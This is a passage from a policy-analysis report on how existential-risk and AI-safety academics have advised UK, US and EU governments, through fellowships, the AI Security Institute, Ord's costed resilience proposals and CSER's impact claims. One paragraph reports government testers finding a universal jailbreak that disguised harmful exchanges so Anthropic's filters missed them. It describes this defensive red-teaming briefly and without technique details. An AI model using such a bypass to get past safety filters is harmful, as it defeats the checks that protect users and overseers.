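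The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates, which change whenever AI companies release better generators. The government had also promised a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in autumn 2026. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a committee chair was still asking in October what progress it had made and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright.

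### Academics at Ofcom and the technology department

Ofcom "occasionally" arranges secondments for later-career academics, according to its *Working with academic researchers* (2024). It repeated this in a report to parliament the following year but named no secondees, so outsiders cannot judge what they achieved. A secondment to Ofcom could be unusually valuable because platforms have been restricting researchers' access to their data. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) describes fewer data tools and greater legal risk for researchers who collect data automatically. Ofcom can formally demand information from companies, so a secondee might see evidence that no university can get, though they might not be able to publish it.

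Most academics Ofcom has named sit on committees. Bangor University's *Ofcom's Research, Evidence and Evaluation Working Group* (2025) reports that Andrew McStay, who studies technology and society, joined a working group on research and evidence for 30 months, taking over from a colleague in the same school. The Act also requires Ofcom to have a committee on misinformation. Ofcom (2025) appointed five new members to it for three years, including the political philosopher Jeffrey Howard and Will Moy, a former head of the fact-checking charity Full Fact. None of the five came from an existential-risk centre.

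The technology department, DSIT, ran its own scheme alongside UKRI's. It advertised 33 placements of 12 months each for a fourth group of fellows, due to start part-time in autumn 2026. DSIT, not a research funder, reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, up to civil service pay levels. Applicants had to be affiliated with one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK, which would exclude many early-career researchers.

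None of the 33 titles mentions online safety or disinformation. The post closest to Marcoci's stated aim is Frontier AI Fellow in the Government Office for Science, who would advise on what AI can do and help the government prepare for its risks. Another fellow would explain pandemic science to officials before the next outbreak. The placements may have changed, because the reorganisation came between the application deadline in May and the start date.

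Earlier fellows worked on online harm. Keri Wong of University College London joined a study of the future of childhood in November 2025 and answered urgent questions about social media. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth worked on ways to measure harms from AI and reviewed other countries' laws to protect internet users, moving to the AI Safety Institute partway through. Both praised the experience in the department's recruitment brochure, where criticism was unlikely to appear.

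Visits can also be much shorter. In March 2025, while the department was paying for Marcoci's monitoring project, John Collomosse spent a week shadowing an official in its AI and disinformation team (Collomosse (2025), in *Trading places in parliament*). A week is long enough to learn what a team needs but too short to do the research.

### Existential risk in an online harms team

An online harms team focuses on people content has hurt or could hurt, such as children, abuse victims or targets of racist threats, while epistemic security researchers look first at a society's ability to act. That ability can suffer even when no single post does much harm. The difference in focus affects which cases the government prepares for.

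In June 2026 Ofcom decided that larger platforms with certain risks, and smaller ones with high risks, should have a plan for crises. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that poses a serious threat to public safety and is highly likely to have caused, or resulted from, a surge in certain illegal content, such as hate, terrorism or foreign interference, or in certain content harmful to children. The 2024 riots would probably qualify, but the rumours about Metro Bank probably would not, because they were neither hate nor terrorism and nobody has shown that a foreign state was behind them. A foreign state is responsible in Seger's banking scenario, but a platform might not know this until the bank had failed.

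Full Fact asked Ofcom to widen the range of content in the protocol, and called for a review of whether the Act can deal with the collective harms of misinformation. Ofcom has little room to do this alone, because parliament limited its duties largely to illegal content and the protection of children. It must also consider economic growth when it writes online safety measures. There is a good reason for the narrow scope, since a regulator that could act against any falsehood likely to weaken society's response to a crisis would have very wide power over political speech, the danger that worries Hobson and Corry.

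The protocol resembles one of the seven priorities from the Demos workshops, but the workshops did not inspire it. Ofcom had put its proposal out to consultation in June 2025, three months before the experts met. CSER's 2020 report had recommended closer monitoring of information during crises, as had others. Ofcom justified the measure by citing recent crises, not extinction risk.

Rare events are also hard to fit into official planning. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The assessment treats AI as a chronic pressure rather than an acute risk. A fellow who warned that AI might gradually destroy the public's ability to agree on facts might be right, but officials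 would have no obvious way to record the warning.

Sundaram's host team at the Foreign Office already worked on weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Marcoci's work in online regulation was further from existential risk, and officials reportedly took up a method Marcoci contributed for estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. The method works just as well for a deepfake before an election as for a pandemic, and officials can use it without accepting any claim about human extinction. They can also keep using it only for elections, so its spread through a department is poor evidence that anyone there takes existential risk more seriously.

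## Case reports from AI institutes and senior advisory posts

Academics have helped to decide what the UK's AI Security Institute works on, whereas a policy fellow joins a team whose officials have already chosen its work. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and several people who have led its research came from universities.

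### Academics at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first research director was Yarin Gal, who taught computer science at Oxford, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Between those two changes, the institute appointed another Oxford professor, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*. In 2025 the institute's *AISI Team* listed three research directors: Gal, Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving, who had come from Google DeepMind.

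These government jobs pay well. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Director* (2025) listed a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 a year. By comparison, UKRI's cap for an entire 18-month fellowship was £170,000.

The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that the government needs its own institute because only a government can test for national security dangers, which requires very sensitive knowledge. AI companies have let the institute examine models before release, under voluntary agreements.

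In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that testers from the institute and its American counterpart had attacked its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. The technique disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring the safeguards rather than blocking only that technique.

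This is better evidence than most case reports offer, because the organisation that made the decision said what caused it. However, Anthropic gains from being seen to cooperate with governments, and outsiders can't credit a particular academic because whole teams did the testing.

Career officials and former intelligence staff have also run the institute. In 2025 its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the technology department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* names his replacement as Adam Beaumont, who had recently started a Cambridge fellowship for officials, like the one Jo Dally held. The UK Government's *Interim Director* confirms that Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. That August the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser, a post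 with access to the prime minister that no policy fellow has. Leung had earlier researched AI governance at Oxford.

### American and European routes

American agencies can borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The university and the agency negotiate who pays, and an assignment can last up to two years and be extended for two more. The academic can then return to the university, as after a British secondment.

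In a second American route, an outside fellowship body selects and pays a specialist to work in a congressional office or an agency. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists this way since 1973. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service do the same for specialists in AI and other new technologies.

The closest American equivalent of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025, so both countries dropped the word "safety" within five months. The centre tests models in cooperation with companies and works on voluntary standards.

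Researchers in the White House may find that the offices closest to decisions have the least time for distant risks. Tantum Collins worked at DeepMind and then on the national security team of the White House science office. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he compared that office with the National Security Council. The council was generally closer to senior leaders' decisions but spent more of its time reacting to events, while the science office did more long-term planning. No single office coordinated AI policy at the time.

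Collins also advised technical experts to drop jargon and philosophical abstraction, read political news, and connect their concerns to what officials already care about. For instance, they could present leadership in AI safety as a source of national prestige in the competition with China. Collins admitted that this meant lowering oneself a little. An honest broker could accept the advice about jargon, but the advice about China is closer to advocacy, since it means choosing an argument for its appeal.

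The European Union consults academics through a scientific panel established under its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's rules allow up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers and serve renewable two-year terms. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026. Panel members do not work inside the AI Office, but their warnings have a defined legal status, unlike a British fellow's note.

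### Anderljung and Ord in Whitehall

Markus Anderljung went on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. Lawfare's biography, *Markus Anderljung*, describes him as head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford. It covers the secondment in half a sentence, with no dates or results, and does not mention whether he worked on risks that no single department is responsible for. A secondee could in principle do so there, because the Cabinet Office coordinates policy across departments.

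Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who put existential risk this century at one in six, has advised the government without holding a post of this kind. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, reported a visit to 10 Downing Street to discuss future technologies with one of the prime minister's special advisers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* lists the Prime Minister's Office among the bodies he has advised, and Edge's *Toby Ord* adds the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. These lists do not show whether he advised each body once or over several years.

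A minister's words are stronger evidence. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, wrote that the government needed to follow and understand the work of organisations like Ord's institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes the passage, which also mentions AI and humanity's prospects. This was a conceptual outcome because she had adopted some of the field's language.

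In 2021 Ord, Anderljung, Leung and eight others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on British resilience to extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Sophie Dannreuther* lists all 11 authors, including Cassidy Nelson, who later sat on the biosecurity council with Sundaram. The group fits Haas's description of an epistemic community, with members taking up government posts, and may also be an example of the narrow circle that "Democratising Risk" criticised.

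### From one in six to £8.26 million

In January 2021 Ord sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. *Three lines of defence* moves from the probability of human extinction to the salary of an administrative assistant, so readers can follow each step from research to proposal.

The first step was a set of probabilities, which Ord called "rough personal estimates". If the separate risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of one in six. AI contributes more than half of the total, and natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute almost nothing.

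The second step was to show that British planning had gaps. For this, Ord relied on research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, two CSER affiliates. They found that the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified list from which departments plan for emergencies, left out unlikely and emerging risks and gave too much weight to recent events. The public version had given a maximum of 100 deaths for emerging infectious diseases. The government had no plan for a lockdown, and nobody was responsible for checking that departments' plans were adequate. Ord added that officials listed volcanic ash as a risk only in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions, although there was good evidence of the danger from the 1700s.

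The third step was to adopt a structure from industry called the three lines of defence. Eight small units in departments and public bodies would manage extreme risks from day to day. A new deputy national security adviser, with an office of 11 including the adviser, would make sure they did. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the system and recommend improvements.

Finally, Ord estimated that the three lines would cost £4.12 million a year and a fund for the first changes another £4.14 million, for a total of £8.26 million. The costs for five of the units are only loosely related to the probabilities.

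| Subject | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Yearly cost of the unit | Yearly cost of first changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | £260,000 | £2.19 million |
| Biological security | 1 in 30 (engineered pandemics) | £514,000 | £318,000 |
| Defence and cyber security | 1 in 1,000 (nuclear war) | £272,000 | £1.63 million |
| Extreme climate change | 1 in 1,000 | £259,000 | None |
| Electrical grid | No separate estimate | £182,000 | None |

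The AI and climate units would cost almost the same, though Ord considered AI a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A unit needs a head and a couple of staff whatever its subject, and some good policies cost the government little. Ord priced compulsory screening of DNA orders at zero, for example. An official's view of the budget therefore need not depend on whether they believe Ord's probabilities.

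Ord also said that better management of extreme risks had an expected value of saving millions of lives, but he did not estimate how much the new structure would reduce the risk. As a rough calculation, a one-in-six chance of losing Britain's 67 million people is an expected loss of about 11 million lives. To save one million of them, the reforms would have to remove about 9% of the total risk, which seems like a lot for a few dozen civil servants to achieve. If the whole world's population counts, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion lives, and removing less than 0.1% of the risk would be enough. The Treasury normally counts benefits to British residents, so its usual approach would require the much larger reduction.

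The costings also contain a slip. The items under defence and cyber security add up to £1.43 million, about £200,000 less than the total Ord gave for them. An official working in government would probably have caught this before a minister saw it.

### What the government adopted

The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. Existential-risk researchers were well represented. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that its founder, Martin Rees, and one of its affiliates, Lord Browne, were members of the committee, and that two of its staff gave oral evidence.

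The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) recommended a structure close to Ord's. It called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to audit departments' plans. In the passage leading up to this recommendation, the committee cited the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the former minister Oliver Letwin and several others, but not Ord. Letwin argued that a minister for resilience would never be senior enough to make the Chancellor spend money on something that was not happening. The proposal therefore had backers with more political experience than Ord, and the committee might well have made it without his evidence.

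The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the principle of stronger checks but postponed a decision on the office and the risk officer. The government was concerned that a new body might make departments feel less responsible for their own risks. Its Resilience Framework then created a Head of Resilience and a directorate for prevention, according to the summary in UK Government (2023).

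In oral evidence transcribed in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that the resilience framework lacked a chief risk officer, an independent institute and the three lines of defence. Another witness, Lord Harris, pointed out that the new resilience director had two bosses. The Centre made the same criticism of the framework in writing, though it noted that the government now accepted that preventing crises costs less than responding to them.

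| Proposal in Ord's evidence | What followed |
|---|---|
| Include more emerging and unlikely risks | The assessment now looks two to five years ahead, where it used to look two |
| Use more outside expertise | Expert panels with independent chairs review the risks |
| A deputy national security adviser for extreme risks | A Head of Resilience for all risks |
| Eight units for extreme risks | Existing lead departments kept responsibility |
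| An independent institute to audit the system | Absent from the framework |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance from 2024 |

The position on lead departments and time horizons comes from the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), published in July. In 2025 the government merged the resilience directorate with the unit that handles immediate crises, three years after separating them. Ginns had welcomed the separation because urgent work used to crowd out long-term planning.

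The longer time horizon is the clearest success, though it changes less than it seems to. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the Lords, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A risk with a 1 in 30 chance of happening in a century, equally likely every year, has a chance of about 1 in 1,500 over two years and 1 in 590 over five. Each point on the assessment's likelihood scale represents a tenfold increase, so the longer horizon raises this risk's score by less than half a point. It helps more with a risk that grows quickly, as many researchers expect AI risk to do.

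The Cabinet Office said in 2022 that it could not usefully assess malicious threats more than two years ahead. An engineered pandemic could begin with an attack, so the extension might not apply to one of the largest risks on Ord's list. The Lords had also wanted 15-year assessments of unlikely and slow-moving risks. The government instead published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, which covers long-term pressures under seven themes, including technology and biosecurity.

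Ord should not be credited with even the partial successes. The Cabinet Office said it had already identified many of the improvements, and several hundred people and organisations contributed to its review of the risk assessment. Broadly, the government adopted ideas that many others also supported and left out those most particular to existential-risk researchers, such as an adviser for extreme risks. AI was the main exception. Ord asked for a three-person AI risk unit, and two years later ministers set up a much larger taskforce, but by then ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest that this timing mattered more than Ord's memo.

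### The dispute over donor money

Ord told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. The independent institute would employ its own head of fundraising. At £1.02 million a year, £5 million would have covered its costs for almost five years, so private donors could have paid for the body that audited the government's handling of the risks they cared about most. Ord was open about the offer, so peers could take it into account.

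Reporters raised the same concern about government staff in September 2023. In Politico's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, Laurie Clarke described the influence of people connected with effective altruism on the British government's new interest in extreme AI risks. The criticism in London was mainly about connections and ideas. Effective altruism is a movement, co-founded by Ord, that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

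In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose grants Cremer and Kemp had counted. Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing attention away from present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the rules it favoured, such as licences for the most advanced models, would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation.

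Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies and that its funders did not choose or place its fellows. Host offices decide which fellows to take and supervise their work, as they do with fellows from older scientific bodies. This answers the charge that a donor gave staff instructions, but it does not fully answer the charge of influence, because offices get donor-funded expertise for free and have to pay for other kinds.

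In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with links to effective altruism. The Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute the following month. Christiano had founded a research non-profit that received grants from Open Philanthropy, but the new post was in government, so the objection concerned Christiano's views and associates. Disclosing who paid the salary would not have resolved it.

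American rules require some disclosure. An academic on assignment under the 1970 act is subject to the main federal laws on conflicts of interest. In the Senate, a supervisor must report anyone who works there for more than four weeks on outside pay, and must name its source. If the source is a fellowship body, a reader has to look up who funds it. British departments do not routinely publish their policy fellows' conflict-of-interest forms.

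Collins's account gives some reason to doubt that donors created the American government's interest in these risks. Collins told Wiblin and Harris that officials had worried for years about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that AI fitted into work they were already doing. Collins did not see anyone in the White House ranking causes the way Open Philanthropy does. The interview appeared on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded, so critics may discount it.

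### Access, independence and staying power

A research director at the AI Security Institute can see unreleased models and classified information about threats, which few policy fellows can. Ord had to describe a secret risk assessment from outside, using public documents and interviews with civil servants. The Lords did not read a version of it until June 2021, five months after Ord wrote, and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret.

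Ord was the most independent of these advisers. As an outsider, he could call the government's planning deficient, propose new bodies and publish the costings without a sensitivity review. A research director who speaks for a government institute has less freedom, as does a policy fellow working under a department's contract. Members of the EU panel fall in between, with a legal right to issue warnings but no control over how the Commission responds.

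How long an adviser's influence lasts depends more on the organisation than on the adviser's rank. A fellow leaves after 18 months. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Ord's proposals might have been forgotten if the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had not kept presenting similar ones to parliament. The AI Security Institute has so far survived a change of government, a new name and the departure of its founding director. Its findings can therefore stay in use after the academics who produced them leave, provided ministers keep paying for the institute.

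## What researchers and officials say in reports and interviews

Documents such as Ord's evidence and the Cabinet Office's reply show what a researcher asked for and what the government did, but seldom why. The people involved can explain some of the reasons. Their accounts may be biased, because researchers are under pressure to report successes and officials may find it easier to blame the system than themselves.

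### CSER's guide to policy engagement

In 2021 CSER asked its own staff what they had learned from advising policymakers. Rios Rojas and colleagues surveyed nine of them, interviewed six for 60 to 90 minutes each, and ran a two-hour focus group with 26. These groups presumably overlapped. The team also interviewed a science-policy broker, whose job is to connect academics with officials, and a policymaker affiliated with CSER, for half an hour each. It asked both interviewees what had made them trust a particular academic. The team did not publish their answers to this question, which was perhaps the most useful in the study.

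Their advice on approaching officials, scattered through a long checklist, amounts to this sequence:

1. Before starting the research, ask policymakers what they need to know, and find a decision that the results could reach in time.
2. Find a way in through a broker, an open consultation or an advisory group. Cultivate political advisers for short-term advocacy and civil servants for long-term advocacy.
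3. Look up each person's interests and history. Concentrate on a few members of parliament instead of courting many.
4. Try out the recommendations on former civil servants. If they call for more money for one thing, suggest what could get less.
5. Bring a one-page briefing as well as the full report, cut the jargon and rehearse answers to likely questions.
6. Afterwards, ask for the "action notes", the list of things officials agreed to do, and check later whether they did them.

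The last step would also produce the best evidence of influence, because officials write the action notes themselves.

Some of the advice suits a campaigner better than a policy fellow. The checklist includes whether researchers have shown politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes, and whether their stories appeal to the emotions. A fellow bound by the Civil Service Code would find it hard to justify doing either. CSER's staff had not settled the difference between "providing information" and "advocacy", since the guide recommends discussing it internally. The university, however, credited CSER's "research and lobbying activity" in its submission to the national research assessment.

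Rios Rojas and colleagues found that policymakers often welcome numbers, but warn that this can backfire. They advise researchers to say clearly when a figure is an estimate, so that officials do not mistake it for the result of a quantitative analysis. The warning matters more in this field than in most. If an official puts Ord's one-in-six estimate in a briefing beside a flood risk calculated from decades of river records, the two figures look equally reliable. Ord labelled his probabilities as rough personal estimates, but such a label is easily lost when somebody shortens the text. In a later version of the guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues add that researchers earn trust by stating their assumptions.

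The 2021 guide lists 11 benefits of policy work, including new contacts and paid consultancy. It also lists five disadvantages, all for the researcher: lost research time, unused advice, difficulty claiming credit, obstacles specific to each engagement, and academic job application forms that cover publications but not policy work. The list leaves out the possibility that a government might follow bad advice, which worried Cremer and Kemp.

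CSER was also unsure how much its efforts had achieved. The guide counts about 50 organisations that staff had worked with, including the Foreign Office, but counts each one once, however much staff had worked with it. It recommends adding a column for the final outcome to the centre's spreadsheet of policy engagements, which suggests that staff had not been recording outcomes systematically. It also offers two opposite strategies, concentrating on a few policy processes or joining as many as possible, without favouring either, though CSER might have been able to choose between them if it had kept a record of outcomes.

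### What the university told the research assessors

The University of Cambridge had to be more definite in its impact statement to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, because assessors would grade it. It supported its claims with documents and six testimonials, none from a serving minister or civil servant. A professor in Finland provided the testimonial for the claim that CSER had inspired the Finnish government to commission a report. To support the claim of "significant influence" on a European Commission white paper on AI, the university supplied copies of the advice CSER had sent, which show that CSER sent the advice but not that it influenced the white paper.

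One of its main claims was that CSER researchers had created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are open to MPs and peers of all parties and have no formal powers. The group's coordinator testified that it "would not exist" without CSER's research. But in a news item about the launch in January 2018, CSER wrote that Cambridge students had created the group, and in another it said only that it had supported the group's formation. The accounts differ partly because Natalie Jones, who co-wrote the paper that recommended the group, was both a doctoral student and a CSER research affiliate. The coordinator was also close to CSER, which had hosted the group's secretariat in its first year, and both people who took over the secretariat in 2019 were CSER affiliates.

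The group's membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021, according to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021). The secretariat cost £63,500 over 13 months. Per month, that is about half of UKRI's maximum for one policy fellow. It met 59% of its own targets and claimed credit for two significant policy changes: a government commitment to review how it assessed risks, and Scottish plans for a Future Generations Commissioner.

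The secretariat had claimed an earlier success in the previous year's report, *APPG on Future Generations impact report*. In its introduction, Sam Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2020), said the group had just gone from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact". The Lords had agreed to the group's request for a committee on how Britain prepares for future risks, and Ord later sent that committee his £8.26 million plan.

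Five years later, Hilton took the unusual step of rating these achievements lower. The review, *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), uses two measures of credit. Attribution is an organisation's share of all the outside work behind a change, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100%. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without that organisation, so if ten organisations each did something essential, each can claim a score of 100%.

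Hilton lowered the impact of the Lords committee and the risk review from high to medium, with 50% attribution and a counterfactual score of 67%. He lowered the impact of the Scottish plans from medium to low, and the group's attribution from 95% to 45%, because other organisations had kept up the pressure. He left the counterfactual score for Scotland at 95%, which seems too high, since Wales already had a future generations commissioner and Scottish politicians could copy the post.

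These are one insider's guesses, but the distinction helps in interpreting the university's testimonials. The statement that something would not exist without CSER is a counterfactual claim, which can be true even if CSER did only a small part of the work.

By 2023 one person was running the group. It ceased to exist after that person had a family emergency early in 2024, and it did not return until November 2025. The university had also cited the group's inquiry into long-term policymaking as an early effect on parliament. The inquiry heard from former heads of the Civil Service and a Nobel laureate in economics, but it had not published a report by December 2025.

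Lord Bird's testimony about the bill on future generations is stronger evidence, because he led the campaign and did not work for CSER, though he was already the group's co-chair and an ally. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill "as it stands". The secretariat helped to redraft it for a parliament with a large Conservative majority, and the new version passed the Lords but ran out of time. When members of the group raised the rights of future generations with the Attorney General, they were told that existing mechanisms were sufficient. Brian and Hilton had noted that bills of this kind are mostly campaigning devices and rarely become law. Bird's statement is good evidence that CSER helped to start a campaign, but the campaign has not changed the law.

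The university also claimed that CSER had changed how AI companies publish their research. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others suggested that some results might need a risk assessment before publication. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, which the university said was "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The university's witness for this claim came not from OpenAI but from the Partnership on AI, a coalition with which CSER staff later worked on publication norms. OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had helped write the report, so the company may have shaped the recommendation as much as it followed it.

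OpenAI released the full model that November. AI companies have since become much more secretive about their methods, though commercial motives might have produced the same secrecy without CSER's report. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety.

### Interviews with policymakers

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and members of companies and civil society groups. Not all of them dealt directly with catastrophic threats. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted, asked for further names, and then coded the transcripts to find common themes.

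The interviewees had little faith in existing arrangements. An epidemiologist who had advised governments predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with homeland security after September 2001. Someone who wrote AI policy was not sure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be. People who dealt with specific problems every day were more inclined to turn the conversation to what they could fix. When asked about threats from future technology, someone in UK research policy ended up discussing practical lessons from COVID-19.

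Several interviewees disliked grand plans. One said that turf battles between agencies would stop a new system from working, however lovely it looked. The table lists the obstacles interviewees described. Its last column is inferred from the terms of secondments and is not a finding of the study.

| Obstacle | What interviewees described | What a policy fellow could do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding; international officials react to the news and to rival agencies | Keep a subject alive between crises, for a year or so |
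| Lack of time | Lawmakers are like single parents with three jobs | Do reading and drafting that nobody else has time for |
| Language | Finance ministries ask what money for "preparedness" will buy, and there is no standard answer | Put the research in terms that officials already use |
| Neglect | Extreme risks drop off the agenda almost by accident | Bring them up at the right meeting |
| Economic and military competition | Governments put their own citizens first; companies may move to countries with looser rules | Very little |

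Nathan and Hyams similarly distinguish failures that institutions could correct without confronting anyone powerful from failures rooted in elections or rivalry between states. An embedded adviser has a realistic chance of fixing only the first kind. They also compare catastrophic risk with climate change, where many officials have accepted the science for years without acting decisively. If the comparison holds, more research and clearer explanations will not be enough to make officials act.

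The interviewees thought that individuals could make a difference, often through small changes in wording. One, who worked to influence legislators, described helping a senior aide in Congress change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it. This instrumental outcome depended on one aide, and voters would not have known who was responsible.

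The people quoted disagreed about whether to use the term "global catastrophic risk". One said that it scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped to mention existential risk to a four-star general within three to five years without being "looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". Congress wrote both "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" into law at the end of 2022, so official language can change quickly, though generals may take longer to accept the terms.

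Many interviewees were most hopeful about action outside government, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and pressure from research funders or insurers. They did not bring up new institutions for the long term, such as a commissioner for future generations, unprompted. This is awkward for CSER, whose best-known parliamentary campaign was for such an institution. Nathan and Hyams leave open whether officials know from experience that these bodies achieve little or are reluctant to propose reforms to the places where they work.

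Some interviewees thought that policymakers deferred too much to people with technical knowledge, and that scientists overestimated their own understanding of policy. Seconding a biologist to a ministry could increase that deference, but it could also correct the biologist's overconfidence about policy.

Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their sixteen interviewees cannot represent policymakers in general. Recruitment favoured people who already knew and trusted researchers in this field, so officials who considered the subject a waste of time were unlikely to be included. The study also found no new obstacles at the level of individual policymakers. The interviewees blamed incentives, institutions and rival states, and saw individuals mainly as a source of hope. Because they work in policymaking themselves, they may not be the best judges of whether individual policymakers are part of the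 problem.

### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, and tries to persuade policymakers himself. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) argues that governments already know enough to greatly reduce the risks from AI. Segerie believes they fail to act because most of the people in charge have never had a serious conversation about catastrophe, and concludes that an extra hour of work would do more good in advocacy than in research. One example is DNA screening, which governments have been slow to require.

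Segerie sorts policymakers into levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, those at Level 1 are convinced of it, those at Level 2 push for action, and those at Level 3 do so even when it requires some personal sacrifice. In Segerie's experience, the median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0, and at least a third of the policymakers Segerie has met at international forums are still below it. These estimates are one advocate's recollections of meetings, not survey results. They may underrepresent policymakers who already agree with an advocate, since those policymakers may have less need to meet one.

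By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie counts roughly three at Level 3. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. If that is typical, a secondment gives an academic access that is very hard to get by asking for a meeting.

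Segerie also blames the field for censoring itself. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, named no risks in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign, but it had removed the risks page from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

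Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader challenged this result by using an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine of those discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Both counts may be right, but they support different conclusions about how much officials have already heard about these risks.

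The essay also cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, a reduction of 84%. Greenblatt told Segerie that the benefit now looked significantly smaller. Replacing 7% with the newer figure of 19% lowers the reduction to 58%. Both figures are estimates, and a minister who had quoted the first would now have to explain the second, which is the kind of problem Rios Rojas and colleagues warned about.

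Readers also objected to the argument itself. One doubted that existing safety practices would be enough even if every company adopted them, in which case research is still a bottleneck. Another pointed out that plans often become useful only after a shock, so they have to be prepared in advance. Segerie answered that officials pick up the plans of people they already trust. Kingdon would agree with both Segerie and the second reader, since a policy window is wasted if there is no worked-out proposal or no one in a position to push it.

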